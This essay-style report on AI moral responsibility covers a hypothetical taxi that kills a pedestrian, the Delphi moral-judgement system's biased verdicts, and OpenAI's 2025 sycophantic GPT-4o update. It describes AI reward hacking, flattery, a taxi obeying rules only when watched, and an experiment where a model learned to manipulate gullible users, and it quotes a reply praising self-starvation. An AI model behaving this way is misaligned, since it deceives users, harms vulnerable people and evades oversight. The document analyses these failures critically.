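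The remaining theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, which seems to imply that Tesber has no desires. Altehenger and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties produce feelings, so nobody can be sure that a machine lacks them. This shows at most that Tesber might have desires on this theory, so the case for the second premise depends on the other three theories.

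If the reward theory is right, the engineer who made profit trigger Tesber's learning signal decided what Tesber would want, and by leaving pedestrians out of that signal also decided what it would be indifferent to. Jo the First had far less control over his son, whom he could influence only by example.

Exactly what the company rewards matters too. If the company also rewarded trips without complaints, Tesber would acquire a desire for such trips. It could satisfy that desire even on a trip where it killed someone, because the victim could not complain. To give Tesber a desire to avoid killing, the company would have to make the reward signal depend on Tesber's own representation of whether anyone had died.

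The reward theory is difficult to apply to real systems. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that the learning mechanism is part of Tesber. But many AI systems learn from rewards only during training, and developers then switch off the learning and release the systems without the scoring procedure. It is unclear whether a released system still has a desire in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense or only habits left by earlier rewards. It could still have desires under the functionalist theories, so the argument could continue without the reward theory.

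### When an absence explains something

Tesber lacks many things, and most of them don't explain what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder compare saying that crops failed because the rains did not come with saying that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth. Either event would have saved the crops, but only the lack of rain is a good explanation. They suggest that something's absence explains an outcome only if its presence would have made a difference in a "nearby possible world", a situation not too unlike the actual one, such as one in which the rains came.

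Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's missing desire is like the missing rain. A programmer might easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber might have acquired one in a different training environment. With that desire, it would have stopped.

They use the same point to answer the objection that, on their theory, toddlers and rattlesnakes would be blameworthy because they also lack a desire for the good. Biology prevents toddlers and snakes from having such a sophisticated desire, so there is no nearby world in which they have it. They add that even if toddlers and snakes did turn out to be blameworthy on the theory, this would be less troubling than it sounds, because attributability doesn't license punishment.

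But this condition has the odd result that Tesber's blameworthiness depends on how easily other people could have made it different. Suppose the manufacturer was so set on building a ruthless taxi that no engineer there would have added concern for pedestrians. The worlds in which Tesber cares about the man are now more remote, so it seems less to blame, although its software and conduct are the same.

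Altehenger and colleagues could reply that nearness depends on how flexible Tesber's design is, not on what its makers wanted. But then a taxi with a more rigid design would be less to blame than Tesber for doing the same thing. Few people would think Travis less ruthless if they learned that nothing could have made him kind.

### Objections from programming and moral understanding

Many people will find it absurd to blame a taxi. Altehenger and colleagues reply that if their conclusion is absurd, then an influential theory of blame or some standard theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. They also think the conclusion sounds less absurd once people realise that blaming the system only involves judging it negatively and disapproving of what it did.

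Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raised a more serious objection in 2019. They argue that robots can't be responsible because other agents "designed, built, and programmed" them to have the characters they have. A robot is like a person who has been manipulated into having bad values.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that arguments about manipulation in the free will literature usually concern whether a person *deserves* harmful blame. If that is what Hakli and Mäkelä mean, there is no conflict, because Tesber may well not deserve it. If they mean attributability, the objection is implausible. If evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and to call someone ruthless is already to disapprove. Altehenger and colleagues add in a note that machines can acquire new desires by learning, just as people form desires beyond those they are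 born with.

The reply is convincing about Travis, because nobody doubts that he has a character, but less convincing about Tesber. A cut brake cable is dangerous whoever cut it, but nobody disapproves of the cable. Tesber differs from the cable in this respect only if it has desires, so the reply is only as strong as the earlier argument that it does.

One could also object that Tesber can't understand moral reasons. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. On that account, an AI system might have free will, but moral responsibility would also require moral cognition, and the story gives no sign that Tesber has any.

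Altehenger and colleagues do not discuss this as a separate objection, but a note about Travis suggests how they would respond. Some readers may suspect that he is a psychopath and therefore not to blame, but Altehenger and colleagues point out that many philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense. By the same reasoning, Tesber could be blameworthy in that sense without understanding why killing is wrong, as long as it was indifferent to killing. They also reject the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that something without feelings cannot have a quality of will, though they don't argue against it at length.

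The comparison with psychopaths is weak in one respect. A psychopath knows that people die when cars run over them. In the story, Tesber detects a man, but we aren't told whether it represents what will happen to him. If it doesn't, Tesber doesn't know what its act does, and part of its failure is factual after all. Altehenger and colleagues could easily add this knowledge to the story, and they probably should, because Travis has it. A language model that can describe in detail what a car does to a body is a better match for Travis than a taxi that has only learned to recognise shapes.

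### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a fuller case that design excuses machines. To be responsible, an agent must control what it does, aim at doing it and know what harm will follow. Courtenage sees control as the obstacle for machines, but thinks they could meet the other two conditions, since designers can program a concept of harm into a machine or let it learn one from examples. Consciousness is not necessary either, because people hold companies responsible without thinking they are conscious.

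Courtenage compares two ways that X, who wants Z to suffer, might interfere with Y. In the first, X secretly arranges things so that Y can only choose between ruining Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account. Y may still be responsible for the choice, because it may be what Y wants to do. In the second, X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y then does what Y wants but is not responsible, because the wants came from X. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control".

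Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. People build machines to achieve their own goals, and they can rely on a machine only if its design settles what it will pursue and how it will choose. Courtenage calls this a permanent excuse. In this report's terms, it is closer to an exemption, because it covers everything the machine will ever do.

Courtenage thinks this argument doesn't excuse companies, though they too have founders and purposes, because a company consists of people whose wills its founders did not design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members have come to care about rivers. A machine's users and engineers, by contrast, are not parts of it. So even if the goal of making money excuses the taxi, the same goal would not excuse Tesber's manufacturer.

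Courtenage considers how a machine might come to act independently of its design. Adding randomness does not achieve this, because the designers chose to include it and the machine doesn't intend the random results. Letting the machine rewrite its own code also fails, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. But Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently vague design might leave the machine enough freedom to be responsible. The example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets.

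Tesber, with its single goal, is far from meeting this threshold. It is harder to say whether general-purpose language models meet it, because their developers choose the training text and the rewards but don't specify most of what the models learn from them.

The analogy with manipulation is imperfect because X wrongs Y by replacing desires that Y already had, whereas there was no earlier Tesber with better desires to replace. Courtenage could say that the source of the desires matters, not what they replaced. But people also get many of their desires from others, and Courtenage accepts that they can still be responsible if the influence is weak enough. So the disagreement is partly about how much influence is compatible with responsibility, and partly about whether blame requires control over the sources of one's will. Altehenger and colleagues think that attributability does not require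 this control, and someone who agrees with them can accept almost everything Courtenage says about design and still call Tesber ruthless.

### Language models and commitment

Language models can talk about right and wrong, which Tesber can't, but Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this makes no difference. Keshet holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself, which means treating an action as its own and answering for it or disowning it. Its thoughts must therefore mean something *to the agent*, a property that Keshet, following John Searle, calls "intrinsic intentionality". If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only malfunctioning, since its display is about temperature just because people use it that way.

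Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and a sampling procedure picks one. The procedure is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, but this randomness is not choice. So-called reasoning models may generate several solutions and select the most consistent, which Keshet still considers statistical selection. A model might generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a defence of breaking them in another, without treating either as binding.

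Keshet describes only the stage in which a model learns to predict human text, and says that sampling is not used in training. In reinforcement learning, however, models sample their own answers during training, and the scores those answers receive are used to change the model. If the reward theory is true, this is the stage in which a model would acquire desires, so Keshet leaves out the best evidence for the other side. Keshet could reply that a reward doesn't make anything meaningful to the model itself, but that would need a separate argument, and the details of sampling would add little to it.

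Keshet also answers functionalists too quickly, by objecting that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't prove that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists usually care about what happens between inputs and outputs as well, and a system could match a person there too.

If Keshet is right that blame requires commitment, Tesber is not to blame either, even though its cameras and wheels give it more contact with the world than a system trained only on text has. Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. They are the only candidates left, but this doesn't show that any of them did something wrong in a particular case.

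### Whether blaming machines has a point

Blaming machines might be useful even if no machine is ever blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to blame them, though other considerations may outweigh it. They do not appeal to retribution, because they deny that making the guilty suffer is good in itself and doubt that blame could hurt a machine.

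Altehenger and Menges think that blame can still serve as protest. Pedestrians who condemn a self-driving car for putting speed above their safety are standing up for themselves, whether or not the car understands. People protest in the same way against slaveholders who died long ago. Blame also signals which norms someone is committed to. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who objects shows the other customers that they have an ally. Blame can start a conversation among bystanders about what was wrong, and it can mark a loss of trust. Altehenger and Menges compare this to the position of Greenpeace's donors after one of its activists parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators. They think a donor could appropriately have responded by sending critical emails or giving less for a while.

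Blame might also change what a machine does. A human supervisor could review complaints and reprogram it, or the machine could learn directly from a large collection of blaming responses. In some ways this could work better than blaming people, because a machine wouldn't resolve to improve and then give in to temptation, and a well-programmed one wouldn't respond by blaming someone else.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, quotes the philosopher Trystan Goetze's view that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void". Altehenger and Menges have a reasonable answer: other people can hear the shouting. But the diner could show the same solidarity by calling the service racist and demanding to see the manager, so it isn't obvious what blaming the robot adds.

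Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is a danger, and that sometimes people should blame only the designer or the company. In other cases, they say, there is nobody besides the AI to blame, or the real culprit is absent when a victim needs support.

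Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that society loses anything of value if it cannot blame machines. People really want blame to reduce harm, repair the harm already done, and create enough trust to cooperate. Gogoshin argues that blame does not reliably achieve these aims even with humans, because it often teaches them to avoid blame rather than to care about the reasons behind it. For example, a driver may keep to the speed limit only to escape a fine.

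Travis is this kind of driver. He follows the rules when someone might see him and ignores them in the dark. A taxi that learned from people's blame might do the same, since people can't blame it for what they don't see. On the reward theory, it would have acquired a desire to avoid blame, which is different from a desire to avoid killing people. So training a taxi on blame could produce the behaviour that Altehenger and Menges hope it would correct.

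Gogoshin's alternative draws on Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. In its early years, Toyota fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid their mistakes and the cars were bad. Later it treated each reported problem as information about the whole process, and quality improved greatly. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors fell sharply. For AI, Gogoshin wants the people a system will affect to take control before anyone deploys it. They should know what it does and how often it fails, and agree that it is needed and serves the public interest.

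This would have been a good way to keep Tesber off the road. But the workers at Toyota were trying to build good cars and sometimes failed. If Tesber's makers left pedestrians out of the reward because pedestrians cost money, there was no honest mistake for anyone to report. Gogoshin may be right that little is lost by not blaming the taxi. It is harder to defend not blaming a company that knowingly sold it, although Gogoshin is sceptical of blame for people too.

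### The people who built Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues say their argument is compatible with blaming Tesber's designers or users but doesn't require it. They don't specify in their story how Tesber came to have its goal, and different histories would fit equally well.

In one case, the company rewards Tesber only for profit. An engineer asks what will happen when a person is in the way, and her manager tells her that the traffic rules will take care of it. In another case, the company also rewards Tesber for protecting people, and tests it for thousands of hours. The taxi keeps learning after its release, and over many nights in empty streets it gradually loses its concern for people and keeps only its desire for profit.

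Tesber is the same in both histories by the time it reaches the lane, and so is the verdict on it, but the verdict on the company differs. In the first history, the company is reckless in the moral sense because it had a warning and went ahead. In the second, it may have taken all reasonable care, unless it should have foreseen that a taxi that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier.

Tesber breaks the rules only when nobody is watching, so the first company could learn very little from an observed road test about how Tesber would behave in a dark lane. The company might point out that Tesber had passed its road tests, but it could have learned much more by reading the reward formula, which gave points for money and none for keeping anyone alive.

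Altehenger and colleagues blame Tesber partly because a programmer could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing. That counts against the company too. Negligence also requires that the programmer could have foreseen the danger, but with a taxi it is hard to see how they couldn't have.

The company's blame would not reduce Tesber's, for the same reasons that Jo's guilt does not reduce his son's. Kiener thinks, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. According to Gogoshin, Kiener has also proposed that people who develop or use an AI system should take on a duty to answer for it, which may include explaining what happened, apologising, looking after the injured and preventing a repetition. Goetze similarly argues that computer professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do even if they are not initially at fault.

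In either history, the company has to take its taxis off the road, search their records for other people left lying in dark lanes, and change the reward before retraining them. A penalty for each reported collision would not be enough, because nobody would have reported this one.

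## Delphi: a moral judge trained on crowd opinions

Tesber's engineers could have found its indifference by reading the reward formula. Delphi is a real system whose errors came from its training examples, so its developers had no such formula to read. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act, such as mowing the lawn at 3 a.m., and got back a short moral judgement. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks. Delphi is now dated, but it is unusually well documented because its developers released the training data, published many of the errors and retrained the model.

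### How Delphi learned its standard

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe building Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They started from UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 that some of them had earlier helped to train on common-sense questions. They then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements they had assembled from existing datasets.

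Nearly nine-tenths of the Norm Bank came from a dataset called Social Chemistry. Its situations came from two Reddit forums (one of them "Am I the Asshole?"), the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of very short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The other datasets contained simple scenarios labeled right or wrong, stories with a moral and an immoral version, social media posts labeled for offensiveness, and pairs of acts from which crowdworkers had picked the less ethical one.

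The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many opinions Delphi was trained on. Social Chemistry holds about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the developers' templates could turn one rule into six training examples. Four presented the act, either plainly or as a question, with or without the situation. The other two gave the rule in its original and reversed forms for Delphi to accept or reject. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

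Delphi classified acts as good, discretionary or bad and added a few words such as "it's rude". It also agreed or disagreed with statements such as "women cannot be scientists", and could rank two acts by how acceptable they were.

On examples Delphi had not seen, a majority of three crowdworkers found its answers plausible 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 60.2% with no examples to follow and 82.8% with thirty. When Delphi had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, it matched the label 80.4% of the time. Counting good and discretionary as the same answer raises this to 93.5%, but a program that never called anything bad would have scored 66.1% on the same measure.

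All of these scores measure agreement with a crowd. If the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, an answer that repeated it would count as correct.

In the journal version, GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, also below Delphi. This is weak evidence about today's models, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the test favours a system that has learned from over a million examples how these particular crowdworkers used their labels. Researchers now also test whether a model can reach a coherent judgement and recognise what information is missing, and they compare its answers with those of ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual short vignettes, six leading models generally did better than non-experts. When the experimenters wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones, the non-experts generally did better.

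Delphi's users usually picked out the relevant facts and put them in one sentence, so its wrong verdicts are harder to explain as failures to identify those facts.

### Genocide, if it creates jobs

Delphi classified "performing genocide" as wrong and "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reports that Delphi also accepted genocide "if it makes everybody happy" and drinking a few beers while driving "because it hurts no one".

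There is no sign that any crowdworker had approved of genocide. Jiang and colleagues explain that Delphi sometimes reversed its verdict on a wrong act when the user added a phrase that usually accompanies good acts. They had deliberately trained it on acts with added circumstances, because circumstances often matter. For instance, ignoring a friend's call is rude, but it's okay during working hours. The Norm Bank was about everyday life and contained little about weighing mass killing against a benefit. So Delphi's training data probably included many cases in which a good purpose made an act acceptable and few in which the act stayed wrong regardless, and Delphi learned to rely on the phrase as the husky program learned to rely on snow.

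Phrases that described no benefit could also change Delphi's verdict. Delphi rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so no moral principle could explain the difference.

### Verdicts that turned on who someone was

According to Dazed, Delphi also judged being straight "more morally acceptable" than being gay, and being a white man more acceptable than being a Black woman. The wording suggests that these answers came from the mode for comparing two acts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, lists Delphi's racially biased answers as an incident.

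The developers had about 28,000 labeled pairs of acts for that mode. Being a Black woman is not an act, so the labels didn't cover it, but the website still returned a ranking. The ranking must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from associations in the web text that T5 was first trained on, or from the Reddit material. Nobody has traced it to particular examples.

Jiang and colleagues looked for bias more systematically. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer for 1.3% of them, or about 105. For groups defined by wealth or class, the error rate was 6.1%.

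When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the failures fell to 0.2%, or about 15 sentences. Many of the original failures may therefore have been factual judgments, since poor people do not always have a given right in practice. The developers attribute the remaining failures, such as those about homeless people and North Koreans, to prejudice in the data.

The test found no failures for gender or sexual orientation. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that Delphi treated gay and straight people alike, but visitors to the website had already found that it didn't by asking a different kind of question.

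### Can a crowd be right about morals?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that better data would not have solved the problem. At best, a model like Delphi gives the answers that a poll of the same crowdworkers would give. Polls work well for some questions whose answers anyone can check. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton reported on in 1907, the average guess came very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality in the same way. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe. They also point out that people change their moral views by arguing with each other, which they can't do with an average.

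Jiang and colleagues reply that someone who believes in objective moral truth could argue that many moral judgements might average out near the truth, as many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out near the right number. They don't commit themselves to this view. But guesses about marbles average out because some are too high and others too low. When a whole population shares a prejudice, the errors all point the same way, and asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

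Delphi's developers mainly reply that it describes what people think and was never meant to say what is right, much as the World Values Survey has collected moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues had already argued that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is giving a verdict, whatever its developers intended.

Delphi was only partly like a survey. A survey reports how many people in a country gave a certain answer, whereas Delphi output a judgment such as "it's okay" with no number or country attached, often about a question the crowdworkers had never been asked.

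The developers' reply also changes what sort of mistake Delphi made. If it only predicts opinion, its answer about genocide and jobs is a factual misclassification, because hardly anyone holds that view, and an answer that repeats a common prejudice is not a mistake. If its outputs are verdicts, both answers are moral misclassifications. Visitors had good reason to take them as verdicts, since the website was named after an oracle and, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute at first billed Delphi as a "moral machine".

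The two errors need different fixes. More labels from the same sort of people would probably correct the answer about genocide, but they would not correct a prejudice those people share, just as more files from the same caseworkers would not have corrected the benefits assistant.

Talat and colleagues also object that a diverse crowd gives conflicting judgements, which are fine for a description but useless as a moral standard. Jiang and colleagues call this objection "philosophically mistaken", because moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi, called this process reflective equilibrium. Conflicting inputs are indeed no obstacle in principle, but somebody has to reconcile them, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't do this in the way these philosophers require.

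### The warnings and the retraining

Carnegie Council recounts that the website had a disclaimer within days of the launch, and that soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Talat and colleagues quote one version of the warning: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." The Verge, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, mentions another statement, that the program was intended for studying the promises and limitations of machine ethics.

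The developers also changed the system. They had removed the comparison mode from the website by the time of the peer-reviewed critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). They used visitors' queries to train an improved model, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each one and correct it if they thought it wrong.

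Delphi+ did as well as Delphi on the Norm Bank, and its failure rate on the human rights sentences was lower, at 0.7% instead of 1.3%. Failures for race and ethnicity fell from 0.63% to 0.13%. Failures for religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, though this increase represents very few sentences.

Delphi+ still depended on a crowd, though the developers had chosen its questions more carefully. A further version, described by Jiang and colleagues, added rules that did not come from crowdworkers. It works roughly like this:

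1. The system splits a sentence such as "mass genocide for greater good" into its parts, and generates paraphrases.
2. Delphi classifies the sentence, the parts and the paraphrases separately.
3. Hand-written rules, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of common moral principles, such as "do not kill", add their own classifications.
4. An algorithm discards classifications that conflict with the others, keeping as many as it can, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

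The result for this sentence is negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The developers don't endorse Gert's theory in particular, but they agree with their critics that crowd opinion needs some outside correction.

### What reasonable care would have required

The developers could foresee prejudice in the data and had included the labelled social media posts to counter racism and sexism. They also knew that a good purpose could mislead a model about terrible acts. A figure from the first Delphi paper, reproduced in the 2022 critique by Talat and colleagues, shows Delphi correctly rejecting the idea of exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the developers admitted in the same paper that Delphi struggled with unlawful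 acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

So the developers already had the right kind of test. Combining a few hundred atrocities with a few dozen pleasant endings would have taken little work and would very likely have exposed the problem before any visitor found it. Leaving out the comparison mode, or blocking comparisons between kinds of people, would have taken even less.

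Care also means not using labels to answer questions the labellers weren't considering. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad" and output that Mormons and pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, which are judgements about health and religious rules. A model that learns the same label for allergies and cruelty is less likely to learn what distinguishes cruelty.

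Jiang and colleagues kept the crowdworkers' judgements unchanged because they thought scientists shouldn't impose their own values on a system. That is a respectable reason for not rewriting labels about everyday matters such as blenders and phone calls, but a poor one for keeping a label they could see was prejudiced. They accept in the journal version of their paper that some value-laden choices were inevitable. Drawing so heavily on Reddit and an American advice column was one such choice.

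The developers also can't pass the responsibility to the crowd. Talat and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers didn't control Delphi or know what it would do with their answers. Talat and colleagues also think crowdsourcing obscures who is accountable, because Delphi's answers seem to come from everyone rather than from anyone in particular. But a fairly small group of people chose the datasets, wrote the templates and opened the website.

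The developers' fault was still probably modest. Delphi was a research project, and an offensive sentence is a much smaller harm than a cold flat in January. No team could have anticipated everything that millions of queries revealed, and the developers put those queries to good use. They were more careless about the launch than about the research, since they could have collected many of the queries from a few hundred invited testers before opening Delphi to the public.

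### Whether a disclaimer is enough

A warning can reduce a developer's fault if it makes harm less likely. Someone who reads and believes that Delphi's answers aren't advice is less likely to rely on its approval when deciding whether to drive after a few beers. But the warning doesn't protect the people an answer is about. A gay teenager who sees Delphi's ranking in a friend's post never ticked a box to accept the warning, and the friend's having done so would be little comfort.

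A disclaimer added days after the launch can't have protected the first visitors. It also shows that the developers now know about the danger, which makes them harder to excuse if they leave an easy fix undone. Delphi's developers did make repairs, and those count more in their favour than the checkboxes do.

Disclaimers are weakest when the user is another program. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to improve computer-generated stories. A language model proposed several next sentences, Delphi scored them, and the program chose from those with the highest scores. In later projects, researchers used Delphi to steer AI agents in text-based games away from harmful acts and to make chatbots safer. None of these programs can read a warning and decide to be careful, so the people who build them have to. Delphi's developers ask researchers who want the Norm Bank to fill in a form, partly to track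 how it is used. This gives the developers both a way and a reason to tell those researchers about a serious error in the data.

### An excuse for something that only classifies

An excuse presupposes a wrong act, and it is doubtful that Delphi acted at all. Tesber drove over someone, but Delphi only produced a few words when a visitor pressed a button, and it had no goal in producing them. It learned by imitating labels rather than by earning rewards, so even the reward theory of desire gives little reason to think that it wanted anything. The case for blaming Delphi is therefore weaker than the case for blaming Tesber. Talat and colleagues distinguish people, who are accountable for what they do, from machines, which only operate.

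People can do wrong by giving a verdict. A doctor who tells a patient that it's safe to drive has done something, even though the patient does the driving. The doctor vouches for the advice and knows that the patient will rely on it. Delphi, by contrast, could not tell whether a question came from a worried driver or a bored journalist, and would have given both the same answer. Its training explains that answer but doesn't reduce Delphi's blame, because Delphi was not to blame in the first place.

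The situation changes once someone uses the output to make decisions. The benefits assistant also only classified, but its "no harm" left a woman in a cold flat because the agency showed reviewers only the files that listed a harm. If an agency gave Delphi the same job, we might ask whether the whole system had an excuse, provided such a system can be blamed at all. The agency would have very little excuse, because it could have read about the genocide answer before using Delphi.

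## The ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery, and the duty to correct it

Unlike Delphi's crowdworkers, who judged the behaviour of strangers, people who rate a chatbot's replies are often judging what it wrote about them, and many like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on such ratings. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

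OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

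Some of the flattery was only silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's answer included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

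That reply accurately describes what the user was doing, including the hunger, but presents the hunger as an achievement.

### How approval becomes the standard of good help

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, combining reward signals for such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

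Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A man writes that he has stopped taking his heart pills and feels wonderful. A cautious reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a congratulatory reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer gives approval a weight of *w*, the cautious reply earns 0.8 + 0.3*w* and the congratulatory one earns 0.5 + 0.9*w*. The congratulatory reply therefore scores higher whenever *w* exceeds 0.5, even if nobody at the company thinks that stopping the pills is a good idea.

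The man also presses the button within seconds, long before he has any heart trouble. If his plan would hurt someone else, that person can't press the button at all.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such ratings can teach a model. The researchers further trained a small, safety-trained Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to do so. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them by signs that they were gullible or dependent, and still gave the others sound advice.

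The researchers also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning, and the models mostly used it to justify whatever the training had rewarded. Approval can therefore distort a model's stated reasons as well as its answers. But another model simulated the ratings, so the experiment can't show how often real users reward such behavior.

Real ratings are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how agreeable answers were in three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries, the gap for such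 claims was −2.3 points, meaning the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Human feedback therefore doesn't have to teach flattery. Whether it does depends largely on who gives it and what the developer asks them to judge. Ratings from a button under a private conversation are more like Chatbot Arena votes than judgments from a panel of annotators, and they may well encourage flattery more than those votes do, because the user has a personal stake in the answer.

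In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. The people with the flattering chatbot became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward flattery that left people less inclined to repair their relationships.

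The April model looks like a case of reward hacking, since the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI reports that Sunday night's new instructions, only a few sentences long, removed much of the problem before the company replaced the model. GPT-4o could therefore still follow the better standard, as could the clerk who wrote "no harm" because she wanted to go home. That weakens any excuse based on its training, if a chatbot can have an excuse at all.

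### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of real users, people liked the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were also more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Managers chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and the company later said this was "the wrong call".

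Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update validated users too readily. Three employees told them that this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

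The A/B test was also poor evidence against the testers' impressions, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the developers had just trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will pass such a test. OpenAI's other tests didn't depend on whether users felt pleased, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The testers noticed a problem that the tests didn't detect, though their impressions were less precise than the test results.

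### Carelessness or an honest mistake?

OpenAI had plenty of warning. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the people who compared answers for one widely used dataset favoured those that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal, although they also favoured truthful ones. Williams and colleagues' experiment, published about six months before the launch, concerned the same kind of rating that OpenAI then added.

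Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, another former employee, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Testing would have been easy, and a delay would have done little harm, since nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT.

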